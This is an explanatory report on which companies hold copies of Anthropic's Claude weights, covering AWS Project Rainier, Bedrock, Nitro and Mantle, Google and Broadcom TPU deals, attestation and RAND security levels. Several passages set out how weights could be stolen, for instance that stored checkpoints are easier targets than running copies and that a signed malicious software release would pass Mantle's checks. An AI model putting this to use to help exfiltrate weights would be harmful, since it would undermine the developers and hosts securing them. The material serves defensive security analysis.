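# Where Claude's weights are held: Anthropic's cloud, chip and data-center partners

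## What it means for a company to hold Claude's weights

Claude is the family of large language models that Anthropic, an AI company based in San Francisco, trains and sells. Anthropic owns very little of the hardware and property it uses to do this. Most of the chips and buildings belong to Amazon, Google, Microsoft, the data-center developer Fluidstack, SpaceX and some smaller firms that rent out graphics processors. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment. By the end of June it had also signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, as Global Data Center Hub reported in *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). Both figures come from the S-1, the registration statement that Anthropic filed publicly with the US securities regulator on 26 October 2026. Anthropic's reliance on other companies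 may change, since it also plans to set up its own data centers, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

A model can run only where its weights are, so a company that houses machines also houses Claude's weights while those machines run Claude. Whether the company's staff could read the weights, copy them or cut Anthropic off from them depends on who controls the building, the software and the decryption keys.

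### Why nobody can recall a stolen copy

Weights are the numbers that training produces. To answer a prompt, the chips turn the text into numbers and combine these with the weights, layer by layer, to calculate a probability for each possible next word. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs, estimates that the largest models have between hundreds of billions and a few trillion weights. Anthropic does not publish the count for Claude.

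A model with one trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, would take up two terabytes and fit on a portable drive. A thief could transfer it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in about four and a half hours. At ten megabits per second, the transfer would take more than eighteen days, which is why a developer might cap outgoing traffic from any server that holds readable weights.

Anthropic can close a customer's account, withdraw a model or add a filter, but these measures work only because requests pass through servers that Anthropic or a partner controls. Someone with the weights and suitable chips doesn't need those servers. They can run the model privately and retrain it to stop refusing requests. Copying the weights leaves the original untouched, so the owner may not notice. A court can order the copies deleted, but it has no way to confirm that all of them have been.

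A model's weights are a single digital object, which makes them easier to secure than a laboratory's research methods but also means that one successful theft takes everything. Research methods are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, as RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out, and some can leak in a short conversation. Anthropic delayed pre-training a new base model by more than a month to strengthen its defenses against theft, Hindustan Times reported in *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Anthropic's S-1 lists states, state-sponsored groups and the company's own insiders among the possible intruders, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*.

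### Why one model exists in many copies

No single accelerator (a chip built for AI work) has enough memory for a large Claude model. Anthropic splits each model across "tens of chips or more", according to its 2025 report *A postmortem of three recent issues*. Each group of chips holds one complete copy of the model and can handle a limited number of requests at a time, so a service with millions of users needs many groups, all loaded with the same weights.

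The postmortem is unusually good evidence about where copies of the weights were, partly because the faults affected only some machines. In it, Anthropic says it deploys Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia GPUs and Google's TPUs. One fault sent ordinary Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for very long prompts, so at least two separate pools of machines held that model. In the worst hour, this happened to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another fault corrupted answers only on the TPU servers behind Anthropic's own interface. It affected Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, so all three were on TPUs in August 2025. The postmortem doesn't give the number of copies or their addresses.

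The list of chips has since grown to include AMD GPUs, according to Anthropic's S-1, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026), though the AMD supply agreement provides its first capacity only in 2027. Tom's Hardware also calculated that less than a third of Anthropic's computing bill for the first half of 2026 went to serving customers. Most of the rest paid for training, research and internal use. The machines used for that work also hold weights, presumably including those of unreleased models.

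### The path of a copy

Pattern Labs and Anthropic set out a reference design for loading weights onto a machine someone else owns without letting the owner read them. The steps below follow a copy of the weights through that design, with the training stage added at the start.

1. During training the weights sit in the memory of the training cluster and change at every step. At intervals the software writes a checkpoint, a saved copy, to storage. Unless the training itself runs in a protected environment, these files are readable, and whoever hosts the cluster is already close to the weights before the model has a name.
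2. Anthropic encrypts the finished checkpoint. In the usual arrangement one key scrambles the weights and a second key, which stays inside a key server, scrambles the first. The encrypted file can then go into ordinary cloud storage, because without the keys it is useless.
3. The encrypted file crosses the network to storage at the serving site. The host now has the file and cannot run it.
4. A server at the site starts up. A security chip takes a fingerprint of each piece of software as it loads, and the hardware signs the resulting record. The server sends this record to the key server together with a freshly made public key. If the fingerprints match the approved software, the key server encrypts the weights' key so that only this one machine can open it, and sends it back.
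5. A small program, the loader, decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators. There they are plain numbers again. Methods for calculating on numbers that stay encrypted do exist, but they are not yet practical at this scale.

The exchange in step 4 is called attestation. A machine must prove cryptographically that it is running approved software before it receives any keys. This normally happens once, at start-up, according to NVIDIA's developer material, so it does not delay individual requests.

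Weights may be held less securely in practice than in the diagram. In *Security*, a talk on data centers and model weights published by the research organization FAR.AI, a speaker says that weights sometimes still sit on researchers' own hardware and laptops. The speaker is describing AI laboratories in general, not Anthropic in particular. Anthropic wrote in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) that it was building a system on this design and that the work was at an early stage. The post names no host that was already running such a system.

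### What the hardware can protect, and against whom

The weights are most vulnerable at step 5, because they are readable there on a machine that another company may control. Confidential computing uses hardware features to shield data from the machine's operator while a program is using it. The processor encrypts the protected program's memory, switches off debugging tools and blocks access even by the operating system. AI models need protection beyond the main processor because, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* notes, the weights also pass through the GPU's memory. Some accelerators have these features built in, such as Nvidia's H100, the example Pattern Labs and Anthropic give. With others, engineers have to attach the chip to a protected program on the main processor. The two companies concede that this method is "not airtight", since the data travels between the two chips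 unencrypted.

A good implementation stops a host's administrator from reading the weights out of memory or off a disk. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists the remaining gaps: physical attack, side channels (leaks through timing, power use and the like), faulty software inside the protected area, and a corrupt administrator of the key server. A host that can't steal Claude's weights can still interrupt Claude by switching the machine off. In the design described in NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*, the platform's operator controls launch and availability but is not trusted with readable weights or keys.

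Under its 2025 plans, Anthropic would rely on its compute providers to secure the physical data center and the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones. Anthropic wrote that this was an interim measure because the methods for sharing encrypted memory with an accelerator were not mature enough.

How strong that defense has to be depends on the attacker, and the scale in common use comes from Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, whose report *Securing AI Model Weights*, written for the research institute RAND, defines five security levels. A system at SL1 can hold off amateurs. SL2 is meant for professional attackers who take opportunities as they come, and SL3 for cybercrime syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers state-sponsored groups and other leading cyber-capable institutions. At SL5 the system can withstand the most capable states even when it is their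 priority target, which takes physical, insider and supply-chain security as well as good software, as Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* spells out. The RAND team identified 38 distinct routes of attack, by the count in Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*. Several of them run through buildings and staff, so a developer with excellent encryption and a careless landlord does not reach the upper levels. (Anthropic's own policy uses a different scale, on which the ASL-3 Security Standard applied to models from Claude Opus 4 on.)

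### Four roles that one company or several may fill

Here, a custodian is an organization whose staff control machines or premises that contain a copy of the weights, whether or not they have permission to read it. Four roles are relevant to identifying the custodians.

- The owner of the chips has legal title to them and collects the rent. Title may allow it to take the chips back if the tenant stops paying. It gives no way into a running machine.
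- The owner or landlord of the building controls doors, power and cooling. If its technicians can walk up to the racks, it is a custodian, and they are the people best placed to attempt a physical attack. A landlord that hands over a shell and leaves the tenant to run it has much less access.
- The operator of the cloud software runs the hypervisor, the storage and the administration tools. Its staff may be unable to log in to a customer's machines and still be able to shut them down, duplicate them or change their security settings, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out.
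- The holder of the decryption keys decides which machines may read the weights at all.

The last role, holding the keys, is easy to overlook because the keys can be in any of three places. The convenient choice is the key service of the same cloud that stores the encrypted weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe how an intruder on Amazon's cloud could take over the model owner's administrator account, find the encrypted weights and their key, edit one access policy and decrypt the weights. The owner can instead run a key server on its own machine, perhaps at another provider, but must then build it well and secure the connection. The third option is to generate the key inside the protected area and never let it leave. RAND's SL4 and SL5 in effect require this option, which is also the hardest to build. Anthropic has described a key server that releases keys after attestation, but has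 not said whose premises it is on.

A single rack of Google's TPUs can involve several companies, not all of which hold Claude's weights. Google designed the chips. An investment vehicle buys the rack with borrowed money and leases it to Anthropic; Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, from a site for investors, reports that Apollo and Blackstone were arranging such a deal. The rack stands in another company's data center, where that company's technicians maintain it. A reseller signs up a bank as a customer and forwards the bank's requests to Anthropic over the internet. Apart from Anthropic, only the data-center company is a custodian here. The investment vehicle may not employ anyone who knows where the rack is, and the reseller handles prompts and answers but never the model. Google may have no role after designing the chips, and its engineers can help with a fault in the running system without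 access to the rack. When a bug in the TPU compiler spoiled some of Claude's answers in 2025, Anthropic sent the compiler's developers a short piece of code that reproduced the error.

Google and Amazon hold Claude's weights because they run machines on which Claude answers requests. Both are also shareholders in Anthropic, but owning shares doesn't give them the weights. According to the blogger thezvi's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, both will receive non-voting shares.

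### What a customer can learn about location

Anthropic sells its first-party service through its own apps and API, and runs the model itself on rented or leased machines. Customers can also buy Claude through the cloud-sold services Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry. Knowing who sells the service isn't enough to tell who operates the servers. *Data residency*, a page in Anthropic's current developer documentation, describes Bedrock and Google Cloud as "partner-operated" platforms. For Foundry, it refers specifically to deployments "hosted on Azure", which suggests that others run elsewhere. Claude Platform on AWS, a separate offering, uses the same location setting as Anthropic's own API.

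If that setting is "global", the default, a request may run in any available geography. If it is "us", the request runs only on infrastructure in the United States, at 1.1 times the standard price, for Claude 4.6 and later models. The reply reports which of the two applied. A customer can therefore learn that a request ran in the United States, but cannot learn the name of any other country, or the city, building, host or type of chip. A second setting governs where Anthropic stores the customer's data, and its only available value is "us". Both settings cover prompts and answers but don't restrict where Anthropic keeps weights, so a customer who pays for US-only processing has no assurance that the same model is not also loaded in other countries. It may well be, since Anthropic says in the S-1 that it is expanding its data centers abroad, though most are in the United States, according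 to TNOnline's *Anthropic cita movimento contra centros de dados nos EUA como um problema*.

Services sold through cloud providers can give a more precise location. On Bedrock and Google Cloud, the customer's choice of endpoint or profile determines the region. HKU SPACE's *Enforcing data residency with single-Region Claude Code on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) describes an organization whose compliance team insisted that Bedrock process its Claude requests in Amazon's London region, not just receive them there. When Bedrock does this, a copy of the weights must be loaded on accelerators in that region, although nobody is required to announce it.

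Anthropic publishes no list of the places that store or run Claude, so each location below is documented, inferred or unknown. A location is documented if Anthropic or the host has stated publicly that Claude trains or runs there, as Anthropic did for TPUs in 2025. It is inferred if nobody has said so but public facts make it likely, as with London. A signed contract for computing capacity supports an inference at most, and only once the capacity exists, because an unfinished data center can't store weights. Everything else is unknown, including the address where each request marked "us" is processed.

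## Amazon: Project Rainier and Claude on Bedrock

Amazon has supplied Anthropic with computing power since 2023 through Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud division. When the companies expanded their agreement in April 2026, Anthropic still called AWS its "primary training and cloud provider".

Claude's weights get onto Amazon's machines in two main ways. Anthropic rents chips from AWS and loads the weights onto them itself, to train new models and run its first-party service. It also delivers finished models to AWS for Amazon Bedrock, a service that sells access to models from many developers. AWS runs the software for Bedrock, and Anthropic's engineers can't log in to those machines.

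### Project Rainier

Most of the public information about the rented chips concerns Project Rainier, a cluster that AWS built with Anthropic. Amazon announced in October 2025 that Rainier was fully operational, with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips and more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its earlier models.

Trainium2 is a chip that AWS designed for AI. AWS puts 16 of them in a server and joins four servers into an "UltraServer" of 64 chips. Within an UltraServer, the chips exchange data over dedicated high-speed cables called NeuronLinks, so all 64 can work on one model. A separate network, Elastic Fabric Adapter, connects UltraServers within and between data centers. A training run can therefore span several buildings, and no single building would then have the whole unfinished model in its chips.

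Amazon also writes that Rainier connects "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, which doesn't match its chip count. Half a million chips make about 7,800 UltraServers, and a million make about 15,600. The chip count is probably the safer figure, since Anthropic also counts in chips.

The cluster spans several data centers in the United States, but Amazon's announcement gives a location for only one, in St. Joseph County, Indiana. Amazon also says Anthropic uses Rainier to build and deploy Claude, so Indiana counts as a documented location for the weights.

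By April 2026, Anthropic was using more than one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude, but it didn't say that all of them were part of Rainier. Amazon's October 2025 forecast that Claude would be on a million chips by the end of the year also covered Claude as a whole, not just the cluster. Several hundred thousand of the chips could be in other AWS data centers, possibly including ones that serve Bedrock.

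At Project Rainier, Amazon owns the chips, runs the buildings and operates the cloud software. These are three of the four roles that determine who can access a copy of Claude's weights. The fourth is holding the decryption keys, and it is unknown who does.

### The contract to 2036 and Amazon's shares

The April 2026 agreement gives Anthropic up to 5 gigawatts of capacity for training and running Claude. Data-center capacity is measured by electricity supply, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Anthropic expected nearly 1 gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 capacity by the end of 2026, so most of the 5 gigawatts is still to come. The agreement also covers Trainium4 and includes an option on later generations. AWS will add capacity for Claude on Bedrock and expand serving in Asia and Europe, both of which will put copies of Claude in more places.

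Anthropic described its commitment to Amazon as more than $100 billion over ten years. The S-1 gives a minimum of $110 billion from May 2026 to April 2036. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that Anthropic owes this money whether or not it uses the capacity.

Amazon has also invested in Anthropic, starting in 2023. It had put in about $8 billion before the April agreement, when it added $5 billion and promised up to $20 billion more. By the time of the S-1, the total was about $18 billion, with up to $15 billion still to come, so Amazon must have paid another $5 billion in between. Even if Amazon pays everything it has promised, its total investment will be less than a third of what Anthropic has to pay AWS.

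The investment has done very well on paper. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued it at $74.2 billion in an April filing, with $42.2 billion in convertible notes (loans that can turn into shares) and the rest in non-voting preferred stock. That valuation assumed Anthropic was worth $380 billion, but by June investors valued the company at $965 billion.

Amazon's economic stake in Anthropic is roughly 9%, according to Bloomberg calculations published by Hindustan Times. Its outstanding notes could convert into another 11%. The terms limit Amazon to 12% in total, but Amazon can waive that limit on its own.

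Amazon's large investment in Anthropic gives it a strong reason to keep Claude's weights safe, but Amazon also sells its own AI models. The S-1 describes the cloud providers as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Amazon's financial interest is therefore only weak evidence of how it would treat the weights. The technical barriers between its staff and the weights are better evidence.

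### How many copies a million chips could hold

Anthropic discloses neither the size of its models nor the share of its Amazon chips that serve customers, so any count of the copies has to start from assumptions. Suppose that a Claude model has 2 trillion weights and that Anthropic stores each one in a single byte. One copy then takes up 2 terabytes. A Trainium2 chip has 96 gigabytes of memory, which gives the following capacities:

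- A single chip can hold less than a twentieth of the model.
- A server with 16 chips has about 1.5 terabytes, which is not quite enough.
- An UltraServer with 64 chips has about 6.1 terabytes. The model fits, with about 4 terabytes left over for the requests it is working on.

If every UltraServer holds one copy, a million chips hold 1,000,000 ÷ 64 = 15,625 copies.

This figure could easily be wrong by a factor of three in either direction. If serving customers takes up the same share of the Amazon chips as it does of Anthropic's computing bill, which is less than a third, then at most about 5,200 UltraServers are answering requests. But if Anthropic can fit the model onto two servers instead of four, a million chips could hold 31,250 copies. Smaller models would need even fewer chips.

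Training takes more memory per copy because the software stores several extra numbers for every weight, such as running averages of recent changes. A common setup needs about 16 bytes per weight in total, so the same model would take up 32 terabytes, or more than five UltraServers.

Amazon's chips alone therefore probably hold thousands of copies of Claude's weights. Most of these would be hard to steal whole, because each is split across dozens of chips and disappears when the machines lose power. A checkpoint in storage is an easier target, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of those there are.

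### Bedrock: a copy in Amazon's own account

Customers who use Claude through Bedrock send their prompts to AWS. AWS runs the model, bills the customer, keeps a fee and passes the rest to Anthropic. Anthropic counted more than 100,000 customers running Claude this way in April 2026. Sales through Amazon, Google and Microsoft made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023.

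AWS divides its cloud into accounts, and an account's owner decides who can use the machines and files in it. AWS also groups its data centers by area into regions, and each region that offers Bedrock has one "Model Deployment Account" per model developer. According to AWS's *Data protection*, the Bedrock team owns and operates these accounts, and the developers have no access to them. After Anthropic delivers a model, Bedrock makes a "deep copy" of Anthropic's inference and training software in the accounts. AWS mentions only software here, but the software needs the weights to answer a prompt, so they must be available to it too.

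AWS seems to have handled this differently in the past. A 2024 answer on the forum AWS re:Post quotes older documentation, in which each developer uploaded its models to an "escrow account" and Bedrock's inference account had permission to call them. In the current documentation, which no longer describes this separation, AWS receives the model and copies it into accounts that its own team runs.

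Anthropic's *Claude in Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-mantle)* confirms to customers that Anthropic personnel have no access to the inference infrastructure. This reassures a bank or hospital that doesn't want Anthropic to see its prompts, but it means Anthropic can't inspect the machines that hold its own weights. If someone at AWS copied the weights, Anthropic would have to learn of it from AWS or through whatever audit rights its contract provides. Neither company has published such terms.

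Anthropic operates a third product, Claude Platform on AWS, while AWS provides the login and billing. When the service launched in May 2026, AWS (2026) said that customer data was processed "outside the AWS security boundary", which doesn't necessarily mean outside Amazon's buildings. Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* says that the company runs the models on AWS infrastructure, though requests from workspaces created before 18 September 2026 might run elsewhere. The service has its own pool of machines, separate from both Bedrock and Anthropic's ordinary API. Amazon's hardware therefore holds at least one more set of copies of the weights, which Anthropic controls.

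### Where Bedrock runs Claude

AWS's *Regional availability by endpoints* lists 34 regions where Bedrock was offered in August 2026, two of them reserved for US government work. If AWS follows its own description, Anthropic's models have a deployment account in each region. But an account can be empty, so this is weak evidence of where the weights are held.

Anthropic lists 27 regions in which a customer can call Claude on Bedrock, but the region that accepts a request doesn't necessarily process it, so the routing options are better evidence of where the weights are held. Under "global" routing, AWS can forward a request from Cape Town to any region with available chips. Geographic routing limits forwarding to a group of regions, such as the EU or Japan. Some regions also offer a single-region option, which keeps the request in the region that received it.

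| Narrowest routing on offer | Regions | Are Claude's weights there? |
|---|---|---|
| Single region | N. Virginia, Ohio, Oregon, Ireland, Stockholm, Tokyo, Melbourne | Yes (documented), since the region has to answer the request itself |
| Geographic group | N. California, Canada Central, Frankfurt, Zurich, Milan, Spain, London, Paris, Osaka, Sydney | Possibly; another region in the group may answer |
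| Global only | Cape Town, Seoul, Mumbai, Hyderabad, Singapore, Jakarta, Calgary, Tel Aviv, UAE, São Paulo | Unknown |

Each geographic group includes at least one region from the first row. AWS could answer every European request from Ireland and Stockholm without keeping a copy of the weights in Frankfurt or Paris. Canada Central belongs to the US group, so AWS may answer a Canadian company's requests in Virginia if the company chooses geographic routing.

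The first row is a minimum. London is in the second row, but the organization whose compliance team insisted on London got single-region processing there, perhaps for a different model or through Bedrock's other endpoint (the web address to which a customer's software sends requests). Anthropic's list also doesn't show which models each region serves. AWS gave this information for one model in April 2026, when *Introducing Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 model in Amazon Bedrock* named N. Virginia, Tokyo, Ireland and Stockholm as the launch regions.

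Customers have fewer routing options for some of the newest models. Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (bedrock-runtime)* lists only global and US routing for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, so a European customer can't keep a Fable 5.2 request in Europe. AWS may hold these weights only in the United States, but a shortage of suitable chips elsewhere could also explain the limit.

Anthropic's list leaves out AWS's two government regions, but we can infer that the weights are probably there too. Bedrock is available in both regions, and Anthropic directs organizations that need FedRAMP High, IL4 or IL5, which are US government standards for handling sensitive data, to Bedrock rather than to Claude Platform on AWS.

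### Nitro: keeping the cloud operator out

On a conventional cloud server, the provider's administrators can log in to the software that manages the customers' virtual machines. From there, a dishonest administrator could read a customer's memory, including any weights in it. AWS introduced its Nitro System in 2017 to remove this route. Wilson (2026), in *Overview of the AWS Nitro System*, a presentation by an Amazon engineer, describes three components:

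1. Nitro Cards take over networking, storage and other input and output. They are separate pieces of hardware, so this work no longer runs on the main processor alongside the customer's programs.
2. The Nitro Hypervisor is a stripped-down hypervisor with no command line and no remote login.
3. The Nitro Security Chip blocks unauthorized changes to the firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine.

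Engineers maintaining a server must use a fixed set of administrative commands. AWS logs and audits these commands, and says that none of them gives even its most senior operators access to customer data. AWS also admits that its engineers sometimes can't investigate a subtle fault on a production machine and must work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. This admission makes the claim somewhat more believable, because AWS would be unlikely to accept this limitation if its staff had a convenient back door.

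The protection extends to Amazon's AI chips. In a statement quoted by AWSInsider (2024), AWS said that no Amazon employee has a mechanism for accessing the data customers send to an accelerator, and it named Trainium among the covered hardware. Anthropic is the customer for the chips it rents, and the weights are its data, so AWS's promise about Nitro, as worded, covers the weights on those machines.

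Nitro does not protect Anthropic from its own mistakes. An intruder who steals an Anthropic engineer's credentials would use the access that Nitro allows customers by design.

### Mantle: keeping Bedrock's own engineers out

Bedrock customers reach Claude through Amazon, whose Bedrock team owns the account in which Claude runs. Nitro alone would not stop that team's engineers from logging in to the machines, just as it doesn't stop Anthropic's engineers from logging in to theirs. AWS's *Isolate data from your own operators* explains that to shut out its own staff, an account owner has to build a system image with no way in and use attestation to confirm that the machine is running it.

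Mantle, the engine that now runs models on Bedrock, applies the same idea. AWS calls the result "zero operator access" and describes it in AWS's *Exploring the zero operator access design of Mantle*. The design works as follows:

1. AWS prepares a locked-down system image that nobody can alter once it is running. The image contains no tools for interactive access: no SSH (the standard program for remote login), no AWS Session Manager and no serial console.
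2. Every update to the inference software needs a cryptographic signature. Mantle checks the signature before it accepts the update.
3. A security module called the NitroTPM measures the software on each machine and signs the result. AWS applies this step specifically to the services that handle model weights and process prompts.
4. The customer's prompt travels to Mantle in encrypted form, and the model answers it inside the locked-down environment.
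5. AWS's engineers administer the system through automated tools and restricted interfaces, which do not give them the prompts or the answers.

An attacker inside AWS would have no way to log in, so they would have to change the software itself. A malicious version that copied the weights elsewhere would pass every check in the list if the right people had signed it. AWS says its administrative tools require several people to approve sensitive operations, but it hasn't said who can sign a Mantle release or whether Anthropic reviews the code that handles its weights. It also doesn't explain who verifies the measurements in step 3, or whether the key to the weights depends on them. In the design that Pattern Labs and Anthropic published, attestation is useful because the key depends on those measurements.

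### Which Claude models run on Mantle

When AWS introduced Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it said the model ran on Bedrock's "next generation inference engine", a phrase it also uses for Mantle. By July, Anthropic's *Claude on Amazon Bedrock (Opus 4.6 and earlier)* listed five models, from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5, that ran on the same infrastructure whichever of Bedrock's two endpoints a customer used. It called the integration for older models "legacy", which suggests that those models still ran on different infrastructure.

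The "bedrock-mantle" and "bedrock-runtime" endpoints use the same Mantle engine despite their different names, according to AWS's *Inference endpoints supported by Amazon Bedrock*, from the documentation for its European cloud. The name "bedrock-mantle" refers only to the endpoint.

In November 2026, Anthropic listed twelve Claude models on the bedrock-mantle endpoint, from Haiku 4.5 to Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1. Mantle certainly runs these. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are available only through bedrock-runtime, but AWS's statement about the shared engine would cover them too. It would also cover Opus 4.6 and the other older models. If so, AWS must have moved those older models to that engine since July, though neither company has announced this.

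### Whether "zero operator access" covers the weights

AWS almost always defines zero operator access in terms of customer data. The summary of the Mantle post on AWS's blog says the design removes any technical means for AWS operators to reach customer data. The post itself gives prompts and completions (the model's answers) as examples of such data. The Opus 4.7 announcement is narrower and says neither Anthropic's nor AWS's operators can see "customer prompts and responses".

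On a strict reading, none of these promises covers Claude's weights on Bedrock, because the weights don't belong to the Bedrock customer. Anthropic supplied them, and AWS calls Anthropic the "model provider" here, not the customer. On Trainium chips that Anthropic rents, the same weights are customer data.

There is a good case for a broader reading. If nobody can log in to a Mantle machine, the weights can't be copied from its memory that way, however AWS classifies them. In a post on its general approach to AI security, AWS (2024) also included weights in the "sensitive AI data" that no unauthorized person should be able to access, whether at the infrastructure operator or at the customer. Wilson's presentation includes a similar requirement, that inference should not expose "inputs or model weights to operators".

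Those are AWS's stated aims, and the design of the running machines supports them. Less is known about what happens before the weights reach those machines. Anthropic delivers a model to AWS, and Bedrock copies it into accounts around the world. While a region serves Claude, it also needs a stored file of the model to load onto new machines. An insider trying to steal the weights would probably look first at that file or the transfer, but AWS has not published who can read the file, who holds its key, or how the model gets from Anthropic to the deployment accounts.

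AWS has made one exception to zero operator access for prompts. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, it keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and its staff may read whatever the automatic filters flag. Some large customers are exempt until the end of 2026. The exception has a reasonable purpose and AWS discloses it, but it shows that AWS can change what its staff can see by rewriting the software that zero operator access depends on.

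### What outsiders have checked

The main independent review of Nitro is by NCC Group, a British security company that AWS hired in late 2022 to examine the system's design. *Public Report* (Redford, 2023) presented the results in May 2023. According to AWS's quotation from the report, NCC Group found "no gaps" that would undermine AWS's claims. Among other things, it confirmed that cloud employees have no mechanism for logging in to the underlying host and that no administrative command can reach customer content there.

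NCC Group's review is useful evidence, but AWS chose and paid the reviewer. NCC Group studied the architecture, focusing on the administrative interfaces, so we can't judge from its findings how well the system would withstand a technician with physical access to a server. The review is also older than both Mantle and the Trainium2 clusters.

In 2026, AWS launched the Nitro Isolation Engine, which comes with 330,000 lines of machine-checked proof, according to Wilson. The proof is meant to show that no information can leak from one virtual machine to another without authorization. That would help against a malicious tenant on the same server, but much less against an insider who can approve new software for the machine that holds the weights.

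There appears to be no public outside review of Mantle, so the public has only AWS's description of it. AWS does commission such reviews for other products. *Amazon Elastic Kubernetes Service gets independent affirmation* announces one for the zero-operator-access design of AWS's service for managing groups of programs. In July 2026, AWS's website also left Bedrock out of its examples of services with no operator access, though AWS didn't present the list as complete. Wilson warns in one slide that claims without assurance are "veneer security". A review of Mantle that followed the weights from delivery to loading would provide that assurance.

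## Google and Broadcom: rented and leased TPUs

Amazon owns the chips, the buildings and the cloud software at Project Rainier, so it is clearly a custodian there. Google's role depends on the contract. Anthropic rents some tensor processing units (TPUs) from Google Cloud, which runs them in its own data centers. Anthropic leases other Google TPUs as complete racks and puts them in buildings that a different company operates. Google is a custodian of any Claude model on the rented TPUs, but it may have no access to a model on the leased racks.

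Google owns the TPU's design and software, Broadcom turns the design into a layout that a factory can produce, and TSMC manufactures the chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom to supply Anthropic with 3.5 gigawatts of Google TPU capacity*. Broadcom also backs most of the debt of the financing company that owns the first racks Anthropic leases, and it collects lease fees from Anthropic.

### From one million TPUs to several gigawatts

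In October 2025, Anthropic announced that it would expand its use of Google Cloud technologies, with up to one million TPUs. It said the expansion was worth "tens of billions of dollars" and expected it to bring well over a gigawatt of capacity online in 2026. Anthropic did not say in the announcement whether all the chips would be in Google's data centers.

The next agreement included Broadcom. On 6 April 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that it had signed up for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs, starting in 2027, with the vast majority in the United States. In a securities filing the same day, Broadcom said that it would supply about 3.5 gigawatts, on top of the gigawatt due in 2026, and that Anthropic's use of the new capacity would depend on Anthropic's continued commercial success.

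Later reports often give 5 gigawatts instead, but they don't all mean the same thing:

- The Decoder's *Anthropic commits $200 billion to Google Cloud over five years* describes 5 gigawatts of server capacity that Google is providing. The $200 billion comes from a report by The Information, and neither company had disclosed a price.
- Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* attributes 5 gigawatts of next-generation TPUs to Google and Broadcom together.
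- 22V Research (2026), drawing on a Broadcom conference call, uses 5 gigawatts for Anthropic's demand in 2027 alone, rising to 10 gigawatts in 2028.

The April figures of 3.5 and 5 gigawatts probably overlap, though this is only an inference from Broadcom's filing. The passage quoted in CRN's *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity* describes the 3.5 gigawatts as "part of" the capacity that Anthropic had committed to. If the total is 5 gigawatts, the other 1.5 would come from Google without passing through Broadcom, and adding the two figures would count most of the capacity twice.

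### What Anthropic owes Google and Broadcom

The S-1 describes these arrangements in dollars, not gigawatts. Anthropic must spend a minimum amount with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and that minimum rose twice as Anthropic revised the filing. It was $111.1 billion in the confidential draft described in Reuters' *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*, and $114.5 billion in the public filing of 26 October. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reported on 2 November that an amended filing had raised it to $121.3 billion. TNOnline's *Anthropic amplia compromissos mínimos firmados com Microsoft e Google* gives the same amount for the version of 10 November.

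If Anthropic uses less than this, it must pay Google the difference. It can cancel only if Google seriously breaches the contract and doesn't fix the breach. The minimum is about $16.5 billion a year, compared with $11 billion a year for Amazon. Anthropic still called Amazon its primary cloud provider and training partner in April, but it has promised Google more money over a shorter period.

The separate equipment leases that involve Broadcom run for five years and will cost about $161.2 billion in rent, excluding interest, according to Tom's Hardware. Some of the leased capacity came online in 2026, and more will follow from 2027. Neither side can cancel unless the other defaults.

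One lease makes up $125.2 billion of this total, according to Reuters' *Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 bn to lease its chips*. The remaining $36 billion is close to the $34.5 billion that lenders have committed to an earlier purchase of just over 1 gigawatt of TPUs for Anthropic. At about $36 billion per gigawatt, the larger lease would cover 3.5 gigawatts, as in Broadcom's April filing. The leases therefore probably cover one gigawatt from 2026 and another 3.5 from 2027. The S-1 doesn't confirm this, since it gives no capacity in gigawatts.

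Anthropic expects to pay Google and other suppliers $125–150 billion for further TPU capacity, to be delivered between 2028 and 2031. In August 2026, the trade publication Capacity wrote about a $150 billion TPU program for Anthropic. The two amounts may overlap, so adding them could count the same spending twice.

Most of this capacity doesn't exist yet, so none of these sums shows where the weights are now.

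### Who runs the rented and the leased machines

The most useful way to divide the agreements is by who can reach the machines.

| | Rented from Google Cloud | Leased, first racks from 2026 | Leased, from 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner of the chips | Google | AI XPV Platform, a financing company | Probably Broadcom, which collects the lease fees |
| Operator of the site | Google | Fluidstack | Not public |
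| Location | Google data centers; which ones is not public | Five US sites | Mostly in the United States; sites not public |
| Custodian besides Anthropic | Google | Fluidstack, and possibly the sites' owners | Unknown |

When Anthropic rents TPUs from Google Cloud, Google's technicians maintain the hardware and Google's software allocates it among customers. Google can shut down the machines that hold Anthropic's model, and Anthropic relies largely on safeguards Google built to protect the model from Google's own staff.

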